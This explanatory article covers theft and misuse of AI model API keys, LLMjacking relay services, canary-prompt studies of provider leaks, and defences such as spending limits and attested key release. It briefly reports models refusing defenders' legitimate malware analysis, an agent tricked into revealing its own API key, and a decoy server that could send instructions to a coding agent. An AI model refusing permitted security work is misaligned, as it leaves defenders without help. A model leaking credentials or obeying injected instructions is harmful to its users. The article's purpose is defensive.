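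One defence against malicious packages is to wait before installing new versions. tl;dr sec describes a free tool by Andrew Nesbitt that sits between a company and the public package registries and holds back each new version for a set period. This protects the company only if somebody else installs the malicious version and notices the problem during that time. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so the tool allows exceptions for individual packages.

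Those fixes can be urgent. A serious flaw in LiteLLM became public on 10 April 2026, and Zenity's decoys recorded attempts to exploit it within days. A company that waited two weeks before installing each new version would have been vulnerable during those attempts.

Tracebit, a company that makes decoy credentials, offers a tool that puts fake AWS keys into a customer's build jobs. If a poisoned package steals everything it finds and the thief tries a fake key, the customer gets a warning. By then the thief also has the real keys, but the customer knows to replace them.

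### The OpenCode Console breach

Anomaly, the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenCode, also runs OpenCode Console, a web service that lets a team share access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, an administrator stores the team's provider keys in Console, which attaches them to the team's requests. Team members never see the keys. This protects a company against employees pasting keys into public code, but it also puts many companies' keys in one place.

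Attackers breached OpenCode on the night of 16 October 2026. OpenCode announced the breach the next day and said that it affected 1.4 per cent of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. In an email to those affected, it blamed "unauthorized access to a legacy system" that it was shutting down. The founder had claimed in July that OpenCode had about 13 million monthly users, but the number of victims can't be calculated from that figure because it doesn't show how many people used Console.

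According to *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, victims reported charges of hundreds of dollars, and in several cases more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned the credits the thieves had spent. OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad said the attackers kept trying to get into the company's systems for 48 hours. His team used AI agents in its defence, but some models refused to analyse the malicious code because their safety filters misclassified the work as an attack. The team made better progress after OpenAI admitted the team to a programme for verified defenders.

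OpenCode called the breach part of a "large-scale distillation attack". Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that sceptics thought this claim went too far. Distillers and people who resell access both need many keys. The unexplained charges are good evidence that someone used the keys, but they don't indicate why. The prompts might, and the model providers are the ones likely to have them.

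### Why an intermediary can't store only hashes

A model provider can store hashes of its customers' keys instead of the keys themselves, but an intermediary such as Console has to send the key with each request it forwards, so it needs the key in readable form, at least briefly.

OpenCode hasn't said how it stored the keys. The usual precaution is to encrypt them in the database and keep the decryption key in a hardware security module. For each request, the service sends one encrypted API key to the module, receives the decrypted key, uses it and discards it. A thief who copies the database or an old backup then can't decrypt the API keys. An intruder who controls the running service can still use the module to decrypt them one by one, although limiting the decryption rate would slow the theft and might expose it.

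This precaution has to cover every copy of the database. Legacy systems are a likely place for it to fail, because they still hold the data but few people look after them.

Customers can limit the damage without relying on the intermediary. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock recommends a separate key for each project, with a spending cap that the model provider enforces. Suppose a company has ten keys, one per project, each capped at $500 a month. If one key leaks from a project's server, the company can lose up to $500 that month and has to replace one key. Separate keys help most when the company also stores them separately, because one breach puts $5,000 at risk if all ten are in Console.

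Once a thief has used up the $500 cap, the provider refuses the project's legitimate requests as well.

After the breach, the security firm Safeguard advised users to create new keys before revoking the old ones, and then to test that the old ones no longer work. This order avoids an interruption, but the thief keeps access until the last program has switched to a new key. When unexplained charges are already appearing, it seems better to disable the old key immediately and accept an outage.

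Intermediaries also collect prompts. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the aggregator 302.ai left a storage area containing 17.6 million files open to the public, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Anyone who found the logs could have read any passwords that customers had typed into those chats. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals found the storage area before 302.ai closed it.

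### Two million decoy prompts

Coding agents routinely send passwords to models, although people rarely type them into chats. An agent reads the files it edits, and any key in those files goes into the prompt. Every company that handles the prompt can then read the key.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to such keys. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained canaries, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Some were web links that existed nowhere else, and others were working AWS keys for empty accounts.

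According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. So if someone later tried one of the AWS keys, Moore could look up which request had carried it, when he had sent it and by which route.

The experiment needed so many canaries because a thief may never try most of the keys they steal. If a thief copies *n* of the decoy keys and tries each one with probability *p*, the chance of catching them is

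1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the thief tries one key in a hundred, a single decoy has a 1 per cent chance of exposing them and 200 decoys have an 87 per cent chance. If the thief tries only one in a thousand, 200 decoys have an 18 per cent chance. A thief who reads the prompts for trade secrets and ignores the keys leaves no trace, so the experiment gives a minimum for the number of leaks.

Dragos published the results on 19 November. It had found signs of break-ins at three companies that host models, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three had known until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tested some within hours, looked for more credentials in the empty accounts and tried to add users so they could return. The stolen keys appeared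 in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The same hosts were processing real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is meant to stop the provider from storing the prompt or response after processing. Moore noted that the flag doesn't help when an attacker is already inside the system. The attacker can still read the prompt while the server is processing it.

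The experiment also found leaks that involved no break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets each request, sellers could keep their customers' prompts by switching on ordinary logging. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a December account from the anoni.net community, adds that the traced sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections who tried the decoy passwords by hand. It also reports that, in the remaining case, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention.

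### Who read the decoys

A canary identifies the request that leaked, but several companies may have handled it. For example, a customer may send a prompt to a router, which passes it to a host, which forwards it to the lab that developed the model. The customer can't tell from a single stolen key which of the three leaked it.

Moore narrowed down the source of the leaks by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If only the requests through one reseller leak, that reseller is the likely source. If requests leak through every reseller of one lab's models, the leak may be at the lab. In another case, the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the attacker was copying data where requests entered the host's systems.

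An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software opens links automatically to check for malicious sites, whereas a login with an AWS key requires a person or their program to try it. But some link openings are hard to explain as routine checks. *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* reports that someone in China opened one link 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and that several other devices then opened it. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, one link ended up in a Chinese company's internal chat.

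Dragos didn't name the three hosts or the marketplace. OpenRouter, which resells many developers' models, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers, withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (some only as a precaution) and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Moore's method so it can keep testing.

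Several companies then published explanations. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises the first three below, and anoni.net's account covers MiniMax's notice.

| Company | Its explanation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts | Prompts from June and July |
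| Phala | An attacker took over a server that ran a DeepSeek model and obtained application credentials | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API | 28 May to 11 November |
| MiniMax | Its security monitoring copied links out of some requests and opened some of them automatically | Not given |

ENTER.CO states that OpenRouter removed Together AI, Phala and Novita. In its announcement, OpenRouter lists those companies' notices but doesn't name the providers it removed, and Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. Phala's dates fit the largest break-in well, but this evidence is circumstantial.

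Together, the notices from Novita and MiniMax explain how a customer could choose one company and have another open the links. MiniMax said it had found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties, apart from the links its system opened. It has switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. Its explanation would account for automatic visits soon after a request, but it fits less well with a link in somebody's chat, although Dragos hasn't said whose chat it was. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* attributes two of the three cases of misuse to MiniMax, but the fuller accounts treat the opened links separately from the three break-ins.

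A customer can guard against this kind of leak by filtering keys out of prompts before they leave the company. The filter recognises strings in known key formats, so it will miss an ordinary password or a private document. A customer can also go directly to a large provider instead of using a router or marketplace, which reduces the number of companies that see each prompt. That provider can still be broken into, and Dragos recorded that large US providers also opened links after a request.

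### A break-in at a protected server

Some hosts use confidential computing to keep prompts secret even from the machine's owner. NEAR AI, which sells such a service, disclosed a break-in on 9 November 2026. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, to run their own code on an inference server.

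The hardware protection kept working. It shuts out the machine's owner and the surrounding software, but SGLang was inside the protected area because it has to read prompts to run the model. The attacker's code was then inside as well. NEAR AI said that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and found two customers' API keys in logs. NEAR AI revoked the keys and patched its servers. A provider that stores only hashes of its customers' keys can still leak readable keys if another part of its system logs incoming requests.

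### Staff, contractors and hidden models

A leaked key can expose models meant for few or no customers, such as unreleased versions. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (May 2025) reported that an xAI employee had published an API key in code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including an unreleased version of Grok and models that seemed to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

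GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, had sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to use xAI's bug bounty programme, and a few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. A 30-day lifetime would have made the key expire by 1 April at the latest. If the alert had also gone to the security team, someone might have disabled the key in March.

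Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of people had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission while Anthropic was offering it only to selected organisations. It said the group used access belonging to someone at an Anthropic contractor and guessed the model's online location. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. This supports Bloomberg's account of where the access took place, but Anthropic did not confirm the contractor's role or the guess.

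Every request to a model API names a model, and the server can check that name against a list of the models the account may use. If the model isn't on the list, the server should refuse the request and return the same error it returns for a model that doesn't exist, as Anthropic's API does for workspaces. A caller who guesses the name of a restricted model then gets neither access nor confirmation that the model exists.

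The check has to run on the server that receives the request, including servers run by vendors. It can't stop someone from misusing an account that is on the list. If the contractor's account had permission to use Mythos Preview, anyone using it would have passed. The xAI key would have passed too, because it authenticated requests as an employee whose account could use all 60 models.

For cases like these, each key needs a shorter list of permitted models than its owner has. An employee testing a public model can use a key that works only for that model, so accidentally publishing the key wouldn't expose the private ones. A contractor's key can cover one model and expire when the project ends. Somebody has to keep these lists up to date, and researchers who switch between dozens of experimental models will be tempted to ask for a key that works for all of them.

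### Servers that ask for no credential

Some companies run models on their own machines with free programs such as Ollama and vLLM. Others run their own gateway to commercial models. If either accepts requests from the internet without a credential, anyone who finds its address can use the owner's hardware or, through a gateway, spend the owner's money at OpenAI or Anthropic. Protecting the gateway's key doesn't prevent this, because a stranger can use the gateway without seeing the key.

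Attackers look for such servers constantly. The security company GreyNoise set up decoy AI systems and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, an average of more than 700 a day, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. One of the two campaigns it identified tested gateways at scale to find those that would forward requests to models from OpenAI, Google and other companies. These figures count attempts on decoys, so they measure attackers' interest, not how many real servers they used.

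In a campaign that researchers named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a commercial operation called silver.inc turned this search into a business. The researchers' honeypots also attracted attackers looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An open MCP server could let a stranger into a company's internal systems, which is more serious than a large bill. The researchers couldn't confirm that these attackers were part of the same campaign.

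Requiring a credential stops opportunistic attackers if the check works. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a flaw in the part of LiteLLM that handles MCP. When LiteLLM failed to validate a token, it treated the caller as having an unrestricted account instead of refusing the request, so any token worked, even a single letter. Attackers tried this on Wiz's decoys. Engineers call this kind of fault "fail-open". SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that another fail-open bug preceded the theft of a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Tests that send only valid tokens can't find these bugs, so the owner also has to check that the server refuses requests with an invalid token and requests with no token.

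Even then, the server's software may have other flaws, as NEAR AI's did. A server reachable only from the company's network is safer than a password-protected one exposed to the internet, but an intruder already on the network can still reach it.

An open server can also endanger the people who use it. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a researcher who put a decoy model server online. Strangers found it, gave it the names of popular models and listed it in directories of "free" services for developers. Someone then connected a coding agent to it. The agent sent the decoy its conversation history, a list of the developer's files and a description of every tool it could run on the developer's machine. The researcher did nothing with this, but a criminal could have sent back instructions for the agent to carry out, such as reading the file that held the developer's API keys.

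## Detecting stolen keys and misused endpoints

A request made with a stolen key passes every check at the API, so evidence of the theft has to come from how someone uses the key or what they change in the account.

Security researchers use the term "LLMjacking" for running models on stolen credentials at the victim's expense. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, a 2024 report from the cloud security company Sysdig, credits Sysdig's own research team with coining it. The term is modelled on "cryptojacking", the hijacking of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

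### How relay services pool stolen keys

One person can rarely use half a million answers in a night, so thieves can make more money by selling the access. They sell it through relay services like the Chinese "transfer stations", which can run on stolen keys as well as false accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes underground markets for stolen model credentials. It calls the gateways that resell stolen access "LLM Mixers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

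Suppose a programmer subscribes to one of these services. Each request then goes as follows.

1. The programmer's coding tool sends a prompt to the relay, with a key that the relay itself issued.
2. The relay checks the subscription and picks a stolen key from its pool that works for the requested model.
3. It swaps its own key for the stolen one, puts the prompt into the provider's format and sends it on.
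4. The provider answers and charges the victim. The relay passes the answer back and records the usage.

If the provider refuses a key, the relay can try another. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* notes that sellers use several accounts so that their service continues when a provider disables one.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, finds that many transfer stations run on a few free, open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api, which handle the billing, choose the model and rotate the real credentials. An operator needs only customers and a supply of keys, which someone else can steal. Google's researchers saw some groups breaking into companies while others ran the resale.

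Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group told a briefing that criminals pay little for private AI accounts but more for corporate ones. Techzine reports that average prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026.

### Jet Night and other cases

Jet Night, one of the services that Google's researchers describe, sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and the researchers concluded that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone is fairly weak evidence of stolen keys, because relay services also save money by sharing subscriptions and substituting cheaper models. But the researchers also tied stolen keys to the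 service, and they think victims revoking their keys probably caused several outages that Jet Night announced on its Telegram channel.

Someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, and the victim's costs came to nearly $1 million. The average rate was therefore at least

500,000 / (8 × 3,600) ≈ 17 calls per second

If the whole bill came from those calls, each cost about $2 and the charges came to roughly $125,000 an hour. That is about four times the $30,000 an hour assumed earlier to compare token lifetimes, an assumption that had looked high. A short chat question costs far less than $2, so the calls probably carried long inputs like those coding agents send.

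Unit 42 has also handled cases with nearly $1 million in charges. In some, the thieves added a company's exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. Unit 42 estimates that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which works out to around a cent per call. A call-count alarm set for this traffic could miss a theft like Jet Night's, where each call cost perhaps 200 times as much. Tracking spending, or at least tokens, seems better than counting calls.

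Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes the fastest burst recorded here, which the security company CrowdStrike reported. In May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a victim's cloud account, about 1,700 a second, before the service's rate limit throttled them. A person watching a dashboard could not have reacted that quickly.

At the other extreme, METR (2026) lost about $600,000 of model credits to a thief over three weeks without noticing. The known charges compare like this:

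| Case | Charges | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's supplier (Help Net Security) | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours, if all the charges date from the counted calls | About $125,000 |
| Unit 42's costliest cases | Nearly $1 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Owner of a stolen Gemini key, by their own account | $82,314 | Two days | About $1,700 |
| METR | About $600,000 in free credits | About three weeks | About $1,200 |

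The Gemini customer normally spent $180 a month, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Charges on those two days were nearly 7,000 times the usual daily rate, which even a crude alarm would have caught. METR lost a similar amount per hour, but its ordinary usage was so heavy that the theft didn't stand out.

### Why billing gave METR no warning

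A thief found a web app that a METR researcher had put online in March 2026, got an AI agent running there to reveal its API key, and used the key on publicly available models. Because the model developer had given METR the credits for free, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the $600,000 as the credits' commercial value, not a direct loss. The free credits also meant that nobody at METR saw a growing bill.

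METR gives three reasons for the delay. First, its evaluations use very large numbers of tokens, and staff working with unreleased models were used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, so a real burst of errors didn't seem unusual. Second, the internal usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. Third, METR wasn't paying for the usage, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and nobody could set a limit on this kind of key.

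METR discovered the theft when it recognised that a large increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation. It could have made that comparison much earlier if each evaluation had had its own key and an expected number of tokens. Any usage on a key with no evaluation running would then have been suspicious. Customers can monitor usage this way even when access is free, because the provider still counts tokens, and they can multiply the count by the list price to get a monetary figure that people will take seriously.

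The developer supplying the credits could see the traffic too. METR says it alerted the developer, which suggests that the developer hadn't raised the alarm itself. METR was known for enormous test runs, so the huge number of requests may not have looked suspicious to the developer.

METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible, set up monitoring for unusual key usage and worked to remove "noise" alerts. Removing the noise may matter as much as the other changes, because staff had learned to ignore rate-limit errors.

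### Signals in the requests

A customer knows what its programs are supposed to do but may see only usage totals for each key. The provider sees every customer's requests but doesn't know about events such as a product launch that would explain a change in a customer's usage.

The program that summarises contracts always calls the same model from the same server, sending long documents and receiving short summaries. If its key ends up in a relay's pool, the requests start to come from the relay's customers, who have nothing in common. In CrowdStrike's case, the requests varied in input and output length and involved several models and regions. A provider can measure all of this without reading prompts, which helps when the customer has asked it not to keep them.

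**Volume** is the easiest signal both to read and for a patient thief to avoid. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew (*What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*) that attackers who don't automate heavy use may go unseen. A relay can also spread its traffic across many stolen keys. Jet Night's 17 calls a second, divided among 1,000 keys, would be about one call a minute on each, which few owners would notice.

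The provider might detect stolen keys by grouping requests by **source network** as well as by key. If one server uses the keys of 1,000 unrelated companies, it is either a relay or a legitimate gateway, and the provider should already know the large gateways. Unit 42 lists twelve addresses that sent malicious calls, three of them within a block of eight. A customer can search its own logs for these addresses, but a relay can rent new ones or send its traffic through residential proxies. For a program with a fixed address, an allowlist works better than searching logs because it blocks a thief's requests from any other address.

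**Model choice** is most useful as a signal when a customer normally uses only a few models. Thieves favour expensive models because relay customers want them. If a key has only ever called a cheap model, its first call to the most expensive one is worth checking, although it may just be a developer trying an upgrade.

Each request's header usually includes the name of the **client software**. Unit 42 gives the example of the default name sent by programs written in the Go language. If the summariser is written in Python, a request with this name is unusual. But many legitimate programs are written in Go, and a thief can put any name in the header, so a familiar name doesn't show that a request is legitimate.

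Thieves often make a **test call** before they use a stolen key heavily. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* describes thieves who limit the model's answer to a single token. This confirms that the key works and costs too little to set off a spending alert. Such a short request is unusual for most programs. If the summariser normally requests 500 tokens, a one-token request from a new address may be the only warning before the key goes on sale. Monitoring tools make similar calls to check that a service is up, so a provider would have to learn which customers use them.

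*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes testing as the step between finding an exposed system and selling access to it. Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 attack sessions on their decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026.

Customers have one check that doesn't depend on predicting what a thief will do. If all of a company's requests go through its own gateway, it can compare the gateway's count with the provider's. If the gateway sent 4,000 requests on Tuesday and the provider charged for 4,900, the other 900 came from outside the gateway, however ordinary they looked. The source may be a forgotten program that still calls the provider directly. The check misses an intruder inside the gateway, because the intruder's requests appear in both counts. Unit 42 recommends a gateway that ties each request to a verified machine, a product its parent company sells.

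### Changes to the account

Unlike an inference key, a stolen administrator login or cloud credential lets a thief change the account, and some of those changes come before the first expensive request.

Misuse is clearest when a company doesn't use AI services in its cloud account. In several of Mandiant's incidents, attackers used stolen keys to turn these services on. Mandiant's first recommendation to defenders, according to Help Net Security, is to watch for such changes. Companies rarely enable a new AI service by accident, so an alert for this should produce few false positives, and it can go off before there is any bill.

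Attackers also commonly create more credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to generate additional API keys and enable services in its victims' projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits. Each account might look new and harmless, but a limit on the whole organisation would still apply, and repeatedly creating and deleting accounts is itself unusual.

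Names don't reliably show whether an account or domain is genuine. One intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills, and another registered a domain that resembled one of the victim's own hosts. An administrator reviewing accounts has to check who created each one, when, and whether anyone had requested it.

Attackers also ask for more capacity. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* summarises an intrusion, described in Google's September 2026 report, in which the attacker created a service account with editing rights, exported its keys and applied for a larger GPU quota. The provider receives every such application, so it can check with the customer before approving one.

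Unit 42 also lists two changes attackers make that directly weaken detection: removing billing limits, and switching off usage alerts and logging. An attacker who controls the account can first disable any alarm that runs inside it. The customer can send a copy of the logs to a separate account with separate administrators, and set an alarm there that goes off if the copies stop arriving. A broken connection will also set off this alarm, but somebody should investigate that anyway.

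### Spending limits

An alert notifies the customer that spending has passed a set amount, whereas a hard limit stops further spending. According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because an interruption would annoy customers whose needs are hard to predict. They bill for the usage later, so the invoice is the first warning, and it may arrive weeks after the theft.

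A spending limit of $500 would have left room for growth for the Gemini customer whose usual bill was $180 a month, and it would have prevented over 99 per cent of the loss if it had taken effect at once. But if a thief runs up $125,000 an hour and the provider takes ten minutes to add up the charges, about $21,000 gets through after the limit is reached. A rate limit doesn't have this problem because the server can apply it to each request as it arrives.

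Anyone who can raise a limit can get around it. TechRadar reports that one attacker kept checking the victim's billing page to monitor the cost. Only a few accounts should therefore be able to change limits, and those accounts shouldn't also create keys or run programs.

An attacker can exploit a hard limit by using it up, which also blocks the customer's own requests. CrowdStrike describes "cost harvesting", in which an attacker uses a company's AI services to hurt it financially. With a hard limit in place, the same attacker could shut down the company's product instead. Separate limits for production and experiments at least prevent an attacker from doing this with a key stolen from a test server.

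### One million keys, 100 of them stolen

All these signals have innocent explanations, and stolen keys are rare. Suppose a provider has a million active keys, of which thieves hold 100. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the stolen keys and has a false-positive rate of only 0.1 per cent. The expected numbers of alarms are:

- stolen keys: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- legitimate keys: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

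Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real, even though the detector is good, because there are nearly 10,000 legitimate keys for each stolen one. If the provider disabled every flagged key, it would stop 95 thieves but cut off about 1,000 honest customers. If a member of staff spent 15 minutes checking each alarm instead, the work would take about 274 hours, and a theft at Jet Night's speed would be over long before then.

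Now add a second signal, such as a source network that the key has never used before. Assume that it appears for 90 per cent of the stolen keys that the detector flagged. How much it helps depends on how often it also appears among the false alarms:

| Rule | Stolen keys flagged | Legitimate keys flagged | Share of alarms that are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
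| Both signals, if 2% of the false alarms also show the second | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Both signals, if 30% of the false alarms also show it | 86 | 300 | 22% |

The last row may be more realistic, because a company that launches its product in another country will have more traffic and new addresses on the same day. The best second signal is one that business growth doesn't cause, such as the one-token test call or an address that also presents other customers' keys.

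Requiring both signals means missing 14 or 15 thefts, compared with five using the first signal alone. A graded response can limit the harm from those extra misses. When only the first signal appears, the provider emails the customer and temporarily caps the key at, say, twice its usual hourly spending. It suspends the key only if both appear. Under the figures in the middle row, 20 honest customers lose service instead of 1,000, and the other 980 get an email and a cap that many won't reach. The nine or ten thieves who showed only the first signal can keep using the keys, but only up to the cap. On a key whose usual spending is $5 an hour, a thief could spend at most $240 a day.

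For a customer like METR, twice the usual amount is still a lot of money. The email can also fail, because an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may reply that everything is fine. The provider should therefore write to a contact whose details haven't changed recently.

### Decoy keys

A decoy key, like the ones Dragos put in prompts, avoids most of the base-rate problem because it has no legitimate users, so any attempt to use it should raise an alarm. Moore (2026) argues in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that companies' AI supply chains need such decoys. A company can also leave them on its own servers where a thief would look, such as in a settings file.

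False alarms can still happen. An employee may find the key and try it, or a security researcher may test it after finding it in public code. Even then, the alarm shows that the key was somewhere other people could read it. Network Security Magazine advises treating any use of the key as an incident.

A few extra decoys improve the odds of an early warning. If a thief copies *n* real keys and *m* decoys and tries them one at a time in random order, the average number of real keys they try before reaching a decoy is

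*n* / (*m* + 1)

With 20 real keys and one decoy, a thief tries ten real keys on average before reaching the decoy. With four decoys, the average number tried before the first decoy falls to four. An automated tool may test the entire list in seconds, so decoys can't stop the thief from testing the real keys. They can warn the company before the keys go into a relay's pool, provided that the alarm starts an automatic response, because Unit 42 saw thieves add keys to a pool within minutes.

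Each location should have its own decoy, as each of Moore's prompts did, to show where the thief has been. The thief's next actions can also be informative. UA.News reports that the attackers who took Moore's AWS keys looked for more credentials and tried to activate models on Amazon Bedrock, which suggests that they also wanted free inference.

Decoys don't help when the thief takes a single key from the system that uses it. METR's attacker asked an agent for its own key and got a real one. A decoy in a nearby file would have helped only if the attacker had also collected and tried whatever else was there.

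### Responding to a stolen key

The order of the response matters, because some of the obvious actions destroy evidence or leave the thief with another way in.

The customer should first stop the spending by disabling the key or, if the intruder can create new ones, turning off the AI service for the whole project. This also stops every legitimate program that depends on the key or service. If one of those programs supports a hospital or a payment system, the customer may prefer to cut the limit to its normal usage and move that program to a new key first, accepting some further loss. It should decide this in advance, because at Jet Night's rate an hour's delay costs $125,000.

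The next step is to remove everything the thief created with the stolen credential. Menow's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out that replacing a key in a program's settings doesn't disable the old one, which the customer has to revoke at the provider. The customer also has to revoke any additional keys, service accounts, access tokens and login sessions. The audit log shows what the stolen credential created, but one of those new accounts may have created another, so the search has to continue until it finds nothing new. METR's attacker had also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server. Had METR replaced only the API key and put the new one on the same server, the attacker could have logged back in and stolen it. The clean-up can break legitimate services if it removes something an honest administrator created during the same days. Disabling an account before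 deleting it makes a mistake reversible and keeps the account's records available.

The company must then preserve the logs before they expire, including the provider's usage records and the account's history of changes. METR stopped the compromised server and made an image, a complete copy of its disk. Stopping a machine takes its service offline and erases anything held only in memory, such as a program the attacker was running. Keeping prompts for the investigation may also conflict with a promise to delete them. But the records may help the company get a refund by showing which calls weren't its own. OpenAI returned stolen credits after the OpenCode breach, though Unit 42 warns that victims have very little recourse.

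Once the logs are safe, the company can look for the source of the leak. The time of the first strange request narrows down when the key leaked, and using a separate key for each program narrows down where. METR traced its theft to the researcher's server, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, and imaged and wiped the researcher's laptop. It then had outside consultants look for any further compromise. Staff who expect to lose their laptop and all access to work systems at once may hesitate to report a mistake, so it helps to explain that these measures are a precaution and to have a spare laptop ready.

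Last, someone has to test that the access has ended by sending a request with the old key from outside the company's network and confirming that the API refuses it. They do the same for each credential the thief created, and repeat the tests after half an hour, because a deleted key may keep working for some minutes. The tests will appear in the logs as attempts to use a stolen key, so the tester should note the exact times. Usage should also stay at the level that the company's own programs generate.

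The company should retest anything it turns back on. During a separate wave of attacks in May 2026, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including one with a bug that could expose unpublished data. It restored that service a few days later and learned of the bug only when an independent researcher reported it.

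## Releasing weight-decryption keys only to verified servers

A provider has to keep the key that decrypts a model's weights away from unverified servers. Cancelling a stolen API key ends the thief's access, but cancelling a decryption key achieves much less, because anyone who has used it may already have copied the weights.

Encryption can't protect the weights all the time, because an inference server needs them in readable form and so must receive the decryption key. Methods for computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judges them too immature for large models.

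### Attested key release

Providers commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key that stays in the key service. They can store the encrypted data key next to the weights because it is useless without the master key.

Before a server can receive the data key, it has to show what software it is running. As it starts, its hardware hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a running value, called the measurement:

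new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component)

The plus sign joins two strings. A toy version of the hash could multiply the old value by 10, add the component's number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Starting from 0, components 3, 5 and 8 give 3, then 35, then 67. Changing the 5 to a 6 makes the final value 77, and loading the 8 before the 5 makes it 94. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to alter a component and still get the approved value.

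The program that handles the weights runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware closes off from all other software. With a fresh challenge added, the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works as follows:

1. The program in the TEE creates a new key pair and contacts the key service, which sends a random challenge.
2. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement, the challenge and the new public key.
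3. The key service checks that the signature leads back to the hardware's maker, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the measurement is on its approved list.
4. It decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the public key from the document.
5. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

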